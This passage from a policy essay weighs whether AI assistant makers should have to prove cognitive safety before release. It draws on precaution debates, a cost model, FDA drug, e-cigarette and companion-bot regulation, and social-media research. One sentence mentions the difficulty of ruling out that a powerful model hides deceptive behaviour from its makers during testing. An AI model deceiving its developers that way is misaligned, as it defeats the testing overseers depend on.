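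Sachs and Steel are right that strong precaution can be coherent, but it may still be a bad rule for a particular product. Sunstein's argument remains a good reason to count what people lose while a product is held back. Sachs himself reserves strong precaution mainly for harms that are widespread, delayed or hard to trace to a cause. He accepts that lawsuits and contracts often suit risks that are easy to identify and affect few people.

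### The case for selling first

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defends the opposite default in the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should be free to introduce new technologies without asking permission, and that society should deal with problems as they appear. In his view, policy built on fear of the worst case keeps the best case from happening and leaves the public with fewer services, higher prices, slower growth and no chance to learn by using the technology. In an interview with the Manhattan Institute, he described innovators as "innocent until proven guilty" but accepted restrictions where somebody makes a compelling case of serious harm, as with a drug that has dangerous side effects.

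*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delay also harms people, often without anyone noticing. The article responds to Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, who had said that the administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe". It argues that officials have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them for letting through a harmful product but hardly ever for the patients who died waiting for a good one. It also warns that start-ups and university laboratories, unlike large companies, cannot afford the paperwork and the wait.

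The point about officials' incentives is a good one, but the deaths caused by delaying a drug can be estimated from trials that measured how well it works. A similar estimate for a delayed AI assistant would require the same kind of study, which permissionless innovation leaves optional. The harms of an early release can be just as hard to see, since people who gradually lose a skill are not counted as victims either.

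Thierer's exception has the same weakness. Somebody has to make the compelling case, but under a permissive regime the company has little reason to gather the evidence. Dealing with problems as they arise works well for harms people notice, such as a crash or a skin reaction.

People can also overstate the conflict between regulation and innovation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which largely shares Thierer's view, cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who calls the supposed tradeoff a "false choice". For instance, a duty to study a product while it is on sale would not delay its release. The disagreement is sharpest over products that would have to wait to go on sale.

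### Putting a price on the two errors

A regulator can err by restricting a safe product or by leaving a harmful one on sale. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists usually take more care to avoid false alarms, because a false claim can mislead researchers for years, whereas several philosophers think regulators should worry more about missing a real harm. That preference makes sense only if missing a harm does more damage than a false alarm, and a simple model shows what that depends on.

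Suppose a company could either release an assistant now or test it first. The model needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the assistant is harmful.
- *H* is what it costs each user per year if it is harmful.
- *D* is the number of years before anyone detects the harm and withdraws the assistant.
- *B* is what each user gains per year if it is safe.
- *T* is the number of years that testing takes.

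If the company releases the assistant at once and it is harmful, each user loses *H* for *D* years. The expected loss is *p* × *HD*. If the company tests first and the assistant turns out to be safe, each user has missed *B* for *T* years, and the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *BT*. Testing first is better when *pHD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*BT*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *BT* / (*BT* + *HD*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that a safe assistant is worth $200 a year to each user and a harmful one costs each user $300 a year. Testing takes one year, and without it the harm would go undetected for five, costing each user $1,500. The company should have to test first if the chance of harm is above 200 / (200 + 1,500), or about 12%. Below that, users do better with immediate release.

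Suppose good monitoring would reveal the harm after one year instead of five. The threshold for requiring testing first rises to 200 / (200 + 300), or 40%. If a regulator thinks the chance of harm is 20%, immediate release under poor monitoring has an expected loss of $300 per user, compared with $160 for testing first, so the regulator should require testing. Good monitoring reduces the expected loss from immediate release to $60, and the regulator should then allow it.

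The table gives the threshold for other combinations, with the same invented values for benefit and harm.

| Time before harm is detected | Six months of testing | One year of testing | Two years of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| 5 years | 6% | 12% | 21% |
| 10 years | 3% | 6% | 12% |

So monitoring after release and proof of safety before it can partly substitute for each other. A company that dislikes testing before release has a reason to offer excellent monitoring, and a campaigner who wants that testing should look for ways to make it quicker. But monitoring shortens *D* only if somebody acts on the results. Researchers were still disputing whether social media harmed teenagers more than a decade after its release, and a warning that leads to another five years of dispute does little to shorten *D*. Releasing a product to everyone at once can also lengthen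 *D*, because it leaves no group of non-users for comparison.

The model assumes that testing always gives the right answer. If a one-year trial would catch only half of all harmful assistants, testing is worth less and the 12% threshold rises to 21%. This is a serious problem for cognitive safety, because a short trial may save time but can't detect a harm that takes three years to develop.

The threshold also works as a rough standard of proof. Once the evidence has brought the chance of harm below 12%, users would on average lose more than they gained from another year of testing, so a company would need to show that its assistant was about 88% likely to be safe. With good monitoring, it would need to show only 60%, which is not much higher than the "more likely than not" standard in an ordinary civil lawsuit.

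### What the calculation leaves out

Some harms continue after a product is withdrawn. Suppose monitoring detects the damage after one year, but users keep losing $300 a year for the four more years they need to recover their skills. Each harmed user then loses $1,500 in total, the same as if detection had taken five years, and the threshold is back at 12%. Monitoring can replace proof before release only to the extent that people recover. Nobody knows how fully people recover after long use of an AI assistant, and a child who missed the years in which others learned to write might recover least.

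The same person can also gain and lose from the same product. If an assistant costs the grant writer $300 a year in lost skill but saves her $200 worth of time, her net loss is only $100 a year, which puts the threshold at about 29%. Companies would be right to insist on this correction, but they should not assume that the user has already made the calculation herself, because she can see the time she saves much more easily than the skill she loses.

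An average doesn't show how losses are distributed. An average cost of $300 per user could mean that every user loses $300, or that one in a hundred loses $30,000 and the rest lose nothing. The formula treats these cases alike, but many people would not accept ruining a few lives to give everyone else small conveniences. Legislators who share that view can give severe harms extra weight or set a separate limit for children and other vulnerable users.

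Nobody has a well-founded estimate of *p*, the chance of harm, for general reasoning after years of use. Some philosophers recommend the maximin rule in such cases, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restricted version by Stephen Gardiner, which applies when probabilities are unknown, the worst outcomes of the other options are unacceptable but realistic, and people care little about gains beyond the guaranteed minimum. The last condition probably fails for AI assistants, since more than a billion people evidently care about the gains. A regulator will have to guess at *p* and state the guess openly, so that someone who puts it at 3% and someone who puts it at 30% can at least see which study would bring them closer together.

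### Who has the evidence, and who can prevent the harm

The consequences of the two errors help decide what should happen to the product in the meantime, but not who should gather the evidence. Sachs attributes the lack of data on American chemicals partly to the fact that the burden of proof fell on the government. This rewarded what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "strategic ignorance", because a company that never tested its product had no bad results to disclose. By 2011, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had entered American commerce, and the Environmental Protection Agency had managed to restrict only five in 35 years. The threat of lawsuits did not solve the problem and probably made it worse, since a company's own research could be used as evidence against it.

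The European Union took the other approach with its chemicals law, REACH. A company that makes or imports ten tons or more of a chemical must submit basic toxicity data before selling it. This rule, which Sachs sums up as "No Data, No Market", gives companies a commercial reason to find out what their products do.

The case for placing the burden of production on AI companies is similar and in some ways stronger. A chemical manufacturer may not know who uses its product, whereas the company behind an AI assistant can usually see how often each customer uses it and whether they ask for answers or explanations. The company can also give two versions of the assistant to randomly chosen groups at little cost. It can't tell from its records how well customers write without the assistant, but it can invite some of them to take a test. An outside researcher running the same studies would have to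 recruit every participant.

This does not mean a company should have to investigate every fear anyone expresses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Alessandra Arcuri under which the two sides share the burden. Those who want regulation must first offer some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the company must then supply information about its product. The trial by Bastani and colleagues probably meets that first requirement for students who use AI to practise mathematics, but the evidence that assistants damage working memory almost certainly does not.

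It also matters who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this idea central to accident law in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, and that one way to do this is to charge the cost of an accident to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. If a $10 guard on a saw would prevent injuries that even careful workers suffer, charging the manufacturer for those injuries will encourage it to fit the guard.

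With AI assistants, the answer depends on the harm. As a precaution, a user can draft the first paragraph alone before asking for help. This takes only effort, but she has to know that she needs to do it. Calabresi later argued, with Jon Hirschoff, that courts should look for the party best placed to weigh a harm against the burden of avoiding it and to act on the result. A company can discover that a design weakens its customers' writing and change the default setting for all of them, but only the user knows whether she wants to keep her skill. It would be sensible to make the company find out and disclose what its product does to people's abilities, and to let informed adults decide whether the trade is worth it. A nine-year-old can't make that decision, so for children the company, the school or a parent would have to take more of the precautions.

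### When a demand for proof becomes a ban

In 2023, people worried about advanced AI debated online whether developers should have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that their models are safe. One objector said this would in effect ban AI development, because nobody knew what such a proof would look like. If officials softened the rule to avoid a ban, the objector expected companies either to submit thousands of pages that only a large compliance department could produce, or to prove something narrow that had little to do with safety. Others preferred the term "burden of evidence", since in practice a developer can report only how hard it searched for problems and what it found.

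The objection is correct about certainty. Requiring certainty sets the formula's threshold at zero, and no study can reduce the chance of harm to zero. Even requiring 95% confidence that a product is safe makes sense only if releasing a harmful product would be 19 times as bad as delaying a safe one. But few defenders of precaution ask for certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a common misconception that they do, and explains that the company would have to prove safety only to a set threshold. Precaution can also take forms other than a ban. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, with research for weak signs of harm, public disclosure for stronger signs and controls for still stronger ones.

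The 2023 debate was also about a different danger. To show that a powerful model will never deceive its makers, a developer has to rule out behaviour that the model might hide during testing. Cognitive harm is easier to study, since researchers already know how to take an assistant away and test how well people write without it. With a large enough trial, a company could show that the average loss in adults' writing skill after a year of use stays within a set limit, though it could not prove that no customer will ever lose a skill.

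The worry that a proof will be too narrow is harder to answer, because a company could test only memory and attention and then advertise its assistant as cognitively safe. Whoever writes the rule must therefore specify which abilities the company has to test, in which users and after how long, or the company will choose.

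## Could an AI assistant be approved in the way drugs are?

For decades, a company has been able to sell a new medicine in the United States only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the company's evidence and agreed that the drug is safe and works. Javorsky argues in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that developers of the most powerful AI systems should likewise have to prove them safe. Congress took more than fifty years to place the full burden of proof on drug makers, and it acted only after two disasters.

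### How drug makers came to bear the burden

Under the first federal drug law, of 1906, companies did not have to send the government any information before selling a drug. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) explains that the government could remove a drug only by proving that its label was false and misleading. From 1912, if a label falsely claimed that the drug cured a disease, officials also had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. Lee Barlett, a former shirt salesman, sold an extract of horsetail weed as a treatment for diabetes. He won in court even though the government showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

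In 1937, a company in Tennessee sold a liquid antibiotic that contained a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It killed 107 people, many of them children. No law required the company to test it for toxicity. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But if the FDA did not act on an application within a set period, the drug was approved automatically.

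That law was still in force in 1960, when a company applied to sell thalidomide, a German sleeping pill, in the United States. Javorsky recounts how Frances Kelsey, a reviewer in her first month at the FDA, turned it down. She knew of reports of nerve damage in people who had taken the drug for more than 18 months, and she thought the company had not provided adequate evidence of safety. The company's representatives visited her dozens of times, but she kept refusing. In 1961, reports arrived from Europe of severe birth defects in children whose mothers had taken thalidomide. The drug harmed an estimated 10,000 or more children.

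Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she first refused to approve it. If the government had needed to prove that the drug was dangerous, it would have had only a few reports of nerve damage to rely on. A rule that makes a company show that its product is safe can protect people from harms nobody has thought of yet, which is a good reason to consider such a rule for a new kind of product.

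The U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962* ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that a drug works, in addition to proving that it is safe. The FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they "do not show that such drug is safe", or if there is too little information to tell. A company therefore cannot get approval when the evidence is unclear. To show that a drug works, the company needs "substantial evidence", which the law defines as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims. This standard is demanding but does not require certainty.

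The burden of proof stays with the company after approval. If new evidence undermines the case for a drug's safety, the FDA can withdraw the drug without proving that it does harm.

### What approval costs in time

Before giving a drug to people, a company tests it in the laboratory and in animals. Human trials then usually run in three phases. In Phase 1, a few dozen volunteers, often healthy, take the drug so researchers can learn how the body handles it and what doses people tolerate. In Phase 2, researchers look for early signs of benefit and for common side effects in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. These trials may therefore stop a dangerous drug after it has harmed only a few people. ChatGPT, by contrast, had an estimated 100 million users within two months of its release.

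The whole process takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025). Critics call the resulting delay the "drug lag". *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) argues that the FDA does more harm than good. It compares drug approvals before and after 1962, the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with "off-label" uses, where doctors prescribe a drug for a purpose the FDA has not assessed.

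The economist Sam Peltzman began this line of criticism in 1973. He found that the number of new drugs reaching the market each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, with little sign that the drugs still being approved were better. Javorsky, who supports an FDA for AI, acknowledges that a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded about one-eightieth as many new drugs in 2010 as in 1950.

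Defenders of the FDA can reply that counting new drugs makes the loss of a useless drug look like a harm. Steven Galson, who ran the FDA's drug centre, told Meadows that many drugs on sale before 1962 did not work for the uses on their labels. The eightyfold decline is also measured from 12 years before the law, and it has other plausible causes, such as the easiest discoveries having already been made. The FDA has also become faster. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that let it employ more reviewers, and by 2002 it aimed to complete reviews within ten months. Accelerated approval lets patients with serious diseases receive a drug based on an early sign such as a shrinking tumour, provided the company later confirms the benefit.

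These replies weaken the critics' estimates but do not show that the delay is harmless. Faster reviews can save only part of the nine years, because companies spend most of that time producing the evidence.

A nine-year wait would make no sense for AI assistants, since ChatGPT has existed for only four. With the earlier model's invented figures and harm that goes undetected for five years, nine years of testing would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were above about 55%. An approval scheme for assistants would need much shorter trials. The FDA's method for studying drugs that impair driving shows that researchers can learn a lot from trials lasting only weeks.

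### How the FDA tests for impaired thinking

Many medicines slow people's reactions or impair their judgement, but it would be unethical to test for this by giving people a drug and recording who crashes. The FDA's *Evaluating Drug Effects on the Ability to Operate a Motor Vehicle* (2017) recommends other ways to test such drugs, though companies do not have to follow it.

The FDA does not rely on patients' own impressions, because a drug that impairs driving may also impair the ability to notice the impairment. Patients' reports of driving well are therefore little reassurance, though reports of nearly falling asleep at the wheel are useful. Crash statistics and side-effect reports are also weak evidence, since crashes are common and have many causes. Both problems arise with AI assistants too.

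Companies therefore test the abilities that drivers need, including alertness, attention, reaction time, perception and executive functions such as planning and self-control. They begin in Phase 1 with sensitive tests that are likely to detect any problem. If the results suggest a risk, the company moves on to more realistic studies in a driving simulator or a real car. A drug that shows no sign of affecting the brain may need no further study.

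In the FDA's example of a driving study, each volunteer goes through four eight-day periods in random order: one on a high dose of the new drug, one on a low dose, one on a placebo, and one on a drug already known to impair driving. Volunteers take the known impairing drug only on the first and last days of its period, so that they don't get used to it. They take a driving test at the beginning and end of each period. If the new drug impairs them less on the eighth day than on the first, they are developing tolerance.

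Researchers call the drug with the known effect a positive control. If the driving test can't detect that drug's effect, it is too weak to show that the new drug is harmless. The positive control also helps people judge the size of any effect the new drug has. The FDA suggests alcohol as an important benchmark, including at blood levels where driving is illegal. Most people find a comparison with drunk driving easier to interpret than a few extra centimetres of drift within a lane.

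AI assistants have no benchmark for harm equivalent to the legal alcohol limit. One candidate benchmark is the unrestricted version of GPT-4 that lowered students' exam scores in the trial by Bastani and colleagues. If a new homework assistant lowered scores as much, a regulator would have good grounds to refuse it. A trial that could not detect the harm from that version of GPT-4 could not show that a new assistant was safe.

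The FDA also tells companies to examine the whole range of results as well as the average. People who take the same dose can have blood levels that differ tenfold, so a drug may badly impair a few people while hardly changing the average.

The FDA's *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs* (2013) halved the recommended dose for women of zolpidem, a sleeping pill best known as Ambien. The drug had been on sale in the United States for about twenty years. New studies had suggested that more than about 50 nanograms of zolpidem per millilitre of blood could impair driving enough to make a crash more likely. Eight hours after taking the standard 10-milligram pill, about 15% of women and 3% of men were still above that level. About 9 million Americans received zolpidem from pharmacies in 2011, and 63% of them were women, so hundreds of thousands of women may have woken up with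 too much of the drug in their blood. The FDA warned that people could be impaired even if they felt fully awake.

The lower doses did not eliminate the problem. About 15% of women who took the reduced dose of a slow-release version were still at or above the threshold the next morning, the same share as among women who took the standard pill before the FDA halved its dose.

Approval does not guarantee that a drug is cognitively safe, but it let the FDA change the recommended dose of zolpidem once it had the evidence, without taking the drug away from people who needed it. A regulator with similar power over AI assistants could order a company to make hints the default for pupils while leaving the product on sale.

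### Supplements and e-cigarettes

Many drugs require a doctor's prescription, but people choose an AI assistant for themselves. They also choose dietary supplements and tobacco for themselves, and American law treats these two products in opposite ways. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets companies sell vitamins, herbs and memory pills without approval. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires companies to get permission before selling new tobacco products, and the FDA extended this requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016.

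| | Dietary supplements | E-cigarettes |
|---|---|---|
| **Before sale** | No approval, though makers must usually notify the FDA of ingredients new since 1994 | The maker needs the FDA's authorisation |
| **Burden of persuasion** | The government must prove that a supplement is unsafe | The maker must show that sale is "appropriate for the protection of the public health" |
| **Whose health counts** | People who take the supplement | The whole population, including non-users who might start |
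| **If the evidence is unclear** | The product stays on sale | The FDA must refuse the product |
| **In practice** | The FDA banned the stimulant ephedra in 2004, nearly seven years after first proposing limits | Many products stayed on sale for years before the FDA reviewed them |

The FDA struggled to take ephedra, an ingredient in slimming pills, off the market even though doctors had linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A supplement that slowly dulled people's memory would be even harder to remove.

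The e-cigarette standard covers non-users because a flavour that helps a smoker quit may also attract a teenager who would never have smoked. AI assistants can affect non-users too, such as a patient whose doctor has become worse at finding growths without software. But regulators would find it harder to choose a comparison for an assistant. They can compare e-cigarettes with the much more dangerous cigarettes they may replace, while an assistant may replace a search engine, a tutor or an hour of hard thinking.

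The law on e-cigarettes is strict, but the FDA applied it late. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025) explains that e-cigarettes reached the American market in the mid-2000s. By 2015, they had overtaken cigarettes among high-school students. The FDA extended the law to them in 2016 but let existing products stay on sale while their makers prepared applications. The deadline eventually fell in September 2020, and by then companies had applied for more than 6 million products. By January 2025, the FDA had authorised 34, all of them tobacco- or menthol-flavoured.

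Companies complained that the FDA had changed its requirements. Before the deadline, the agency had said that it did not expect long-term studies. In July 2021, an internal memo advised that an application would probably fail without a randomised trial or a study that followed users over time. A month later, another memo allowed other studies if they reliably compared users of sweet flavours with users of tobacco flavours. A federal appeals court concluded that the FDA had pulled a "regulatory switcheroo", as Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*.

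In April 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of that ruling. It found the FDA's refusals consistent enough with its earlier guidance and allowed the agency to develop its standard case by case. But it told the appeals court to reconsider whether the FDA's failure to read the companies' plans for keeping children away had affected the outcome. In a separate case that year, the Court let shops challenge the FDA's refusals, so a manufacturer can now sue alongside a shop in another part of the country to bring its case before a friendlier court.

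In May 2026, the FDA authorised its first fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes, made by Glas. *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (Perrone, 2026) reports that Glas's three-month study found no significant difference between its fruit flavours and a tobacco flavour in helping smokers quit. The FDA had previously required such a difference, but it waived the requirement for Glas because users have to unlock each device, which made young people unlikely to use it. *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (Anderson, 2026) reports that in August an appeals court overturned refusals covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products. The court ruled that the FDA had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban".

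The FDA's reviews came so late that it was trying to remove products that people already used and shops already sold. A regulator that began reviewing AI assistants today would have the same problem, with more than a billion users. The lawsuits show why a regulator should say exactly what studies it wants before companies apply. The Glas decision suggests that a company can sometimes win approval by changing the product's design, even if its evidence of benefit is no better.

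### Why general chatbots are not medical devices

The FDA can't simply apply its existing rules to AI assistants. Under American law, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment for depression needs the FDA's permission, but one that sells the same chatbot as a friend or a writing aid does not, regardless of how the chatbot affects people's health.

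The FDA also has a general wellness policy, revised in January 2026, under which it leaves alone low-risk products that promote a healthy life without claiming to treat a disease. The 2019 version listed better concentration, problem-solving and decision-making as examples of acceptable aims. A company could therefore promise to improve its customers' thinking without the FDA checking whether the product harms it, although consumer law requires evidence for the promise.

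The distinction is hardest to maintain when people use chatbots as therapists. In November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed AI chatbots for mental health. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (2026) reports that the campaign group Public Citizen urged the FDA to require at least two well-designed randomised trials of any such product. By early February 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI psychotherapy chatbots.

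Reason's *Chatbots Are Not Medical Devices* opposes extending the rules to wellness chatbots. It argues that these chatbots teach general coping skills, and that paperwork and fees of more than $11,000 a year would make them more expensive for people who can't find a therapist. It cites a study in which 72% of people who used an app called Ash for ten weeks said they felt less lonely. This figure alone is weak evidence, because some of them might have felt less lonely without the app. The article also cites a 51% fall in depressive symptoms among users of another chatbot, Therabot. That result comes from a randomised trial, so at least one developer has produced the kind of evidence that approval would require.

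In *From Bans to Recalls*, a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, Bernstein (2026) proposes regulating companion bots by their impact on health instead of their makers' intentions. Companion bots are chatbots that simulate human relationships, and Bernstein includes the companion features of general products such as ChatGPT. Before releasing a new companion bot, a company would have to show that the bot has safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. The proposal would not cover a bot that only plans trips, and it focuses more on social skills than on writing or reasoning.

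Since many companion bots are already on sale, Bernstein considers the power to recall them more urgent than approval. Several proposed laws would stop children from using companion bots. Bernstein argues that these laws, usually described as bans, are really recalls, because a company could redesign its product and return to the market. Drug companies often do something similar. The FDA initially turns down more than a third of drug applications, and most companies that fix the faults and reapply eventually win approval.

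Javorsky asks how anyone could "recall bytes". Recalling an AI model would be hard once people had downloaded it to their own computers. But companies run most popular assistants on their own servers, so they could switch off a harmful feature for everyone. Bernstein points out that carmakers already correct some defects through remote software updates. Switching off a feature would not, however, restore any skills that users had lost.

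Calling a ban a recall also obscures who has to prove what. The government must show that a car has a safety defect before it can force the carmaker to recall it. The FDA must find a reasonable probability that a medical device would cause serious harm to health or death before it can order a recall. The proposed laws on companion bots would take a whole class of products away from children without a finding about each one, and Bernstein would make companies prove their products safe before bringing them back. This resembles drug approval more than an ordinary recall. There are good reasons to want it, since an ordinary recall would do little about a gradual loss of skill that the government could not yet prove.

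Bernstein believes the change would not require expanding the FDA's authority, but Congress would probably have to amend the current law because it defines a device by its intended use. The FDA tried in 1996 to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given the agency that power, and Congress granted it only in 2009. Legislators would also have to decide how large an impact on health counts, since television and video games affect health too.

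### Approving a product that keeps changing

The FDA approves a particular chemical at particular doses, whereas an AI company may update its model every few weeks or months. If every update required a year-long trial, the company would have replaced each version before the trial ended.

Generic medicines suggest a partial solution. A company that copies an approved drug does not have to repeat the original trials if it shows that its version delivers the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood over the same time. The FDA then accepts that the effects will be the same. An AI company could similarly run a long trial of one version and then quickly compare each new version with it. This method works for drugs because researchers know that blood levels predict a drug's effects, but nobody has found a quick measurement that predicts how an assistant will affect people over a year.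 The trial by Bastani and colleagues suggests measuring how readily an assistant gives students full answers, but researchers would first have to confirm that this predicts lasting harm.

The FDA already lets makers of AI medical devices submit a plan for future changes along with the product. If it approves the plan, they can make those changes without applying again. Similar plans could cover routine updates to an assistant, while a new feature or a different default for children would need new evidence. Bernstein adds that companies change their products under commercial pressure, so regulators should monitor a companion bot for as long as people use it.

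Another objection is that an assistant has too many uses for anyone to test. The grant writer may also use hers to plan meals, settle arguments and understand tax forms. But the FDA does not test every use of a drug either. It judges whether the drug is safe under the conditions on its label, and doctors can prescribe it for other purposes. A regulator could similarly approve an assistant for a specific purpose, such as helping teenagers with homework. No doctor would supervise its other uses, so a narrow approval might offer little protection. However, an AI company can often detect and restrict unapproved uses, which a drug company cannot do once its pills leave the pharmacy.

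The lack of a placebo is less of a problem. A drug trial can use dummy pills to hide from patients whether they are taking the drug, but people always know whether they have a chatbot. The 1962 law requires well-controlled studies, but a control doesn't have to be a placebo. Researchers can compare an assistant with a search engine, or randomly give people different versions of the same assistant, as Cheng and colleagues did with their agreeable and critical chatbots. Placebos also remove the effects of people's expectations, and some of those effects matter here. If people try less hard because they know help is available, researchers should count this as an effect of the product.

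### Approval and freedom of speech

An AI assistant also differs from a drug because it produces words. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from publishing something until an official permits it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court held that the censor bears the burden of proving that a film is not protected speech. Drug law places the burden on the company. If an assistant's answers are protected speech, a law that made the company prove them harmless before anyone could read them would probably be unconstitutional.

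Uncertain evidence might also defeat a narrower law that protected only children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The state relied on studies that found a correlation between such games and aggression, but the Court held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that ambiguous proof was not enough. Much of the evidence about long-term use of AI assistants is also correlational.

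Bernstein replies that courts have so far declined to treat the output of companion bots as protected speech. A jury also found Meta and YouTube liable in 2026 for the design of their products, not for what people said on them. Bernstein argues that a law aimed at design would face a more lenient constitutional test than one aimed at content. This may be right, but a few early rulings and one jury's verdict do not settle the question. Design is also hard to separate from content when the problem is sycophancy. A message urging people to return to an app is clearly a design feature, but telling a user he was right to shout at his sister is an opinion.

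Congress could reduce the constitutional risk by letting companies sell the assistant but requiring them to test how well people perform without it and report the results. Companies might still object, since the First Amendment also limits what the government can force them to say. But a duty to report facts about a product would be easier to defend than a rule that kept an assistant from answering anyone until the FDA approved it.

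## What did it cost to release social media first and study it afterwards?

No American law imposed even that duty on social media companies. Facebook spread from one university to the next between 2004 and 2006, then opened to the public. Neither its owner, Meta, nor the companies behind YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok had to show that their products were safe for the teenagers who later joined. Anyone who thought these products were harmful had to prove it. American teenagers now spend nearly five hours a day on social media, according to *Social media is harming adolescents at a scale large enough* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026). Researchers still disagree about how much damage this does, but juries and state governments have acted.

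### The scientific dispute

Some of the harm is barely disputed. In an internal Instagram survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Researchers disagree mainly about gradual harm, especially whether long hours of ordinary use make adolescents depressed and anxious.

Haidt is a psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* made him the best-known critic of social media. He and Rausch, his co-author on the chapter, argue that social media is unsafe for the adolescents who use it today. They also argue that its spread in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in adolescent mental illness that followed in many Western countries, though they consider this harder to establish.

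They ask readers to judge safety by the standard of an ordinary civil lawsuit, "the preponderance of the evidence". In their view, wrongly calling social media unsafe would do little harm, since children would only have to wait until 16 or so, while wrongly calling it safe would be catastrophic. The civil standard suits cases where both errors are about equally bad, so if they are right about the harms, they could have asked for a lower one. But waiting may do more harm than they think. In a survey they cite, 74% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% said it made them feel they had people to support them.

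In a survey of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, those who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than an hour. However, Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies and found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and overall well-being. Haidt and Rausch object that overall well-being mixes depression with things like social connection. Hancock and colleagues found correlations of 0.13 for depression alone and 0.18 for anxiety.

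These correlations still look small, but a small correlation can accompany a large difference in risk. Suppose one adolescent in five is a heavy user, and 16% of heavy users are depressed, compared with 8% of everyone else. Heavy users are then twice as likely to be depressed, yet the correlation between heavy use and depression is only about 0.11, because most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed adolescents are not heavy users. *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* argues that reporting only correlations can hide a risk concentrated among heavy users.

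Neither way of presenting the numbers shows what causes what. The psychologist Candice Odgers wrote in *Nature* that when studies do find associations over time, they suggest that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support this, and point to a study of 6,595 American adolescents in which heavy use predicted later symptoms. UnHerd's *The case against social media bans* (2026) describes a summary of 24 studies that followed people over time. About nine found no overall relationship, eight found that heavier use led to worse mental health, six found effects only in certain groups, such as girls or heavy users, and one found the opposite. Most of these studies therefore found harm in at least some users, but researchers who examine enough groups will find an effect in one of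 them by chance.

Experiments can separate cause from effect, and Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis of 32 trials in which some participants cut down on social media or gave it up. Their depression scores improved by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. The trials had 5,544 participants in total, or about 173 each, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than about 0.43 standard deviations, more than twice the pooled estimate. Researchers therefore have to combine trials, and the result depends on which ones they include. When Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 studies, he found an effect of 0.088, which could be due to chance. A reanalysis of his data found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse and longer breaks made them feel better, so the average had hidden two opposite effects.

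Participants in these trials also know that they have given up social media and may expect to feel better. Many studies in the field tested adults instead of adolescents. According to Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, Odgers argues that no study has tested whether removing social media improves teenagers' mental health.

Even an effect this small could matter across a population. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7% of people would score below 41. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the average gain in the trials, that share would fall to about 5%, and depression would fall by roughly a third. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on everyone gaining equally and on results from volunteers applying to a whole population. If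 the people nearest the cutoff gained nothing, the same average improvement would not prevent any depression.

The international evidence is also mixed. Between 2015 and 2018, average life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories. But *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside North America and Western Europe, young people's happiness has not declined relative to adults', although social media is equally prevalent there. On balance, the evidence that heavy use harms some adolescents is considerably stronger than the evidence that social media caused the general decline.

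Researchers have studied social media's effects on thinking less than its effects on mood. City Journal's *Social Media Hurts Kids' Brains. Or Maybe Not?* (2026) describes a study in which children whose social media use rose most before their teens tended to have weaker verbal and spatial memory than similar children who stayed off it. The study drew criticism almost immediately. It shows only an association, and children with weaker memories may differ in other ways that lead them to spend more time online.

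### How the comparison group disappeared

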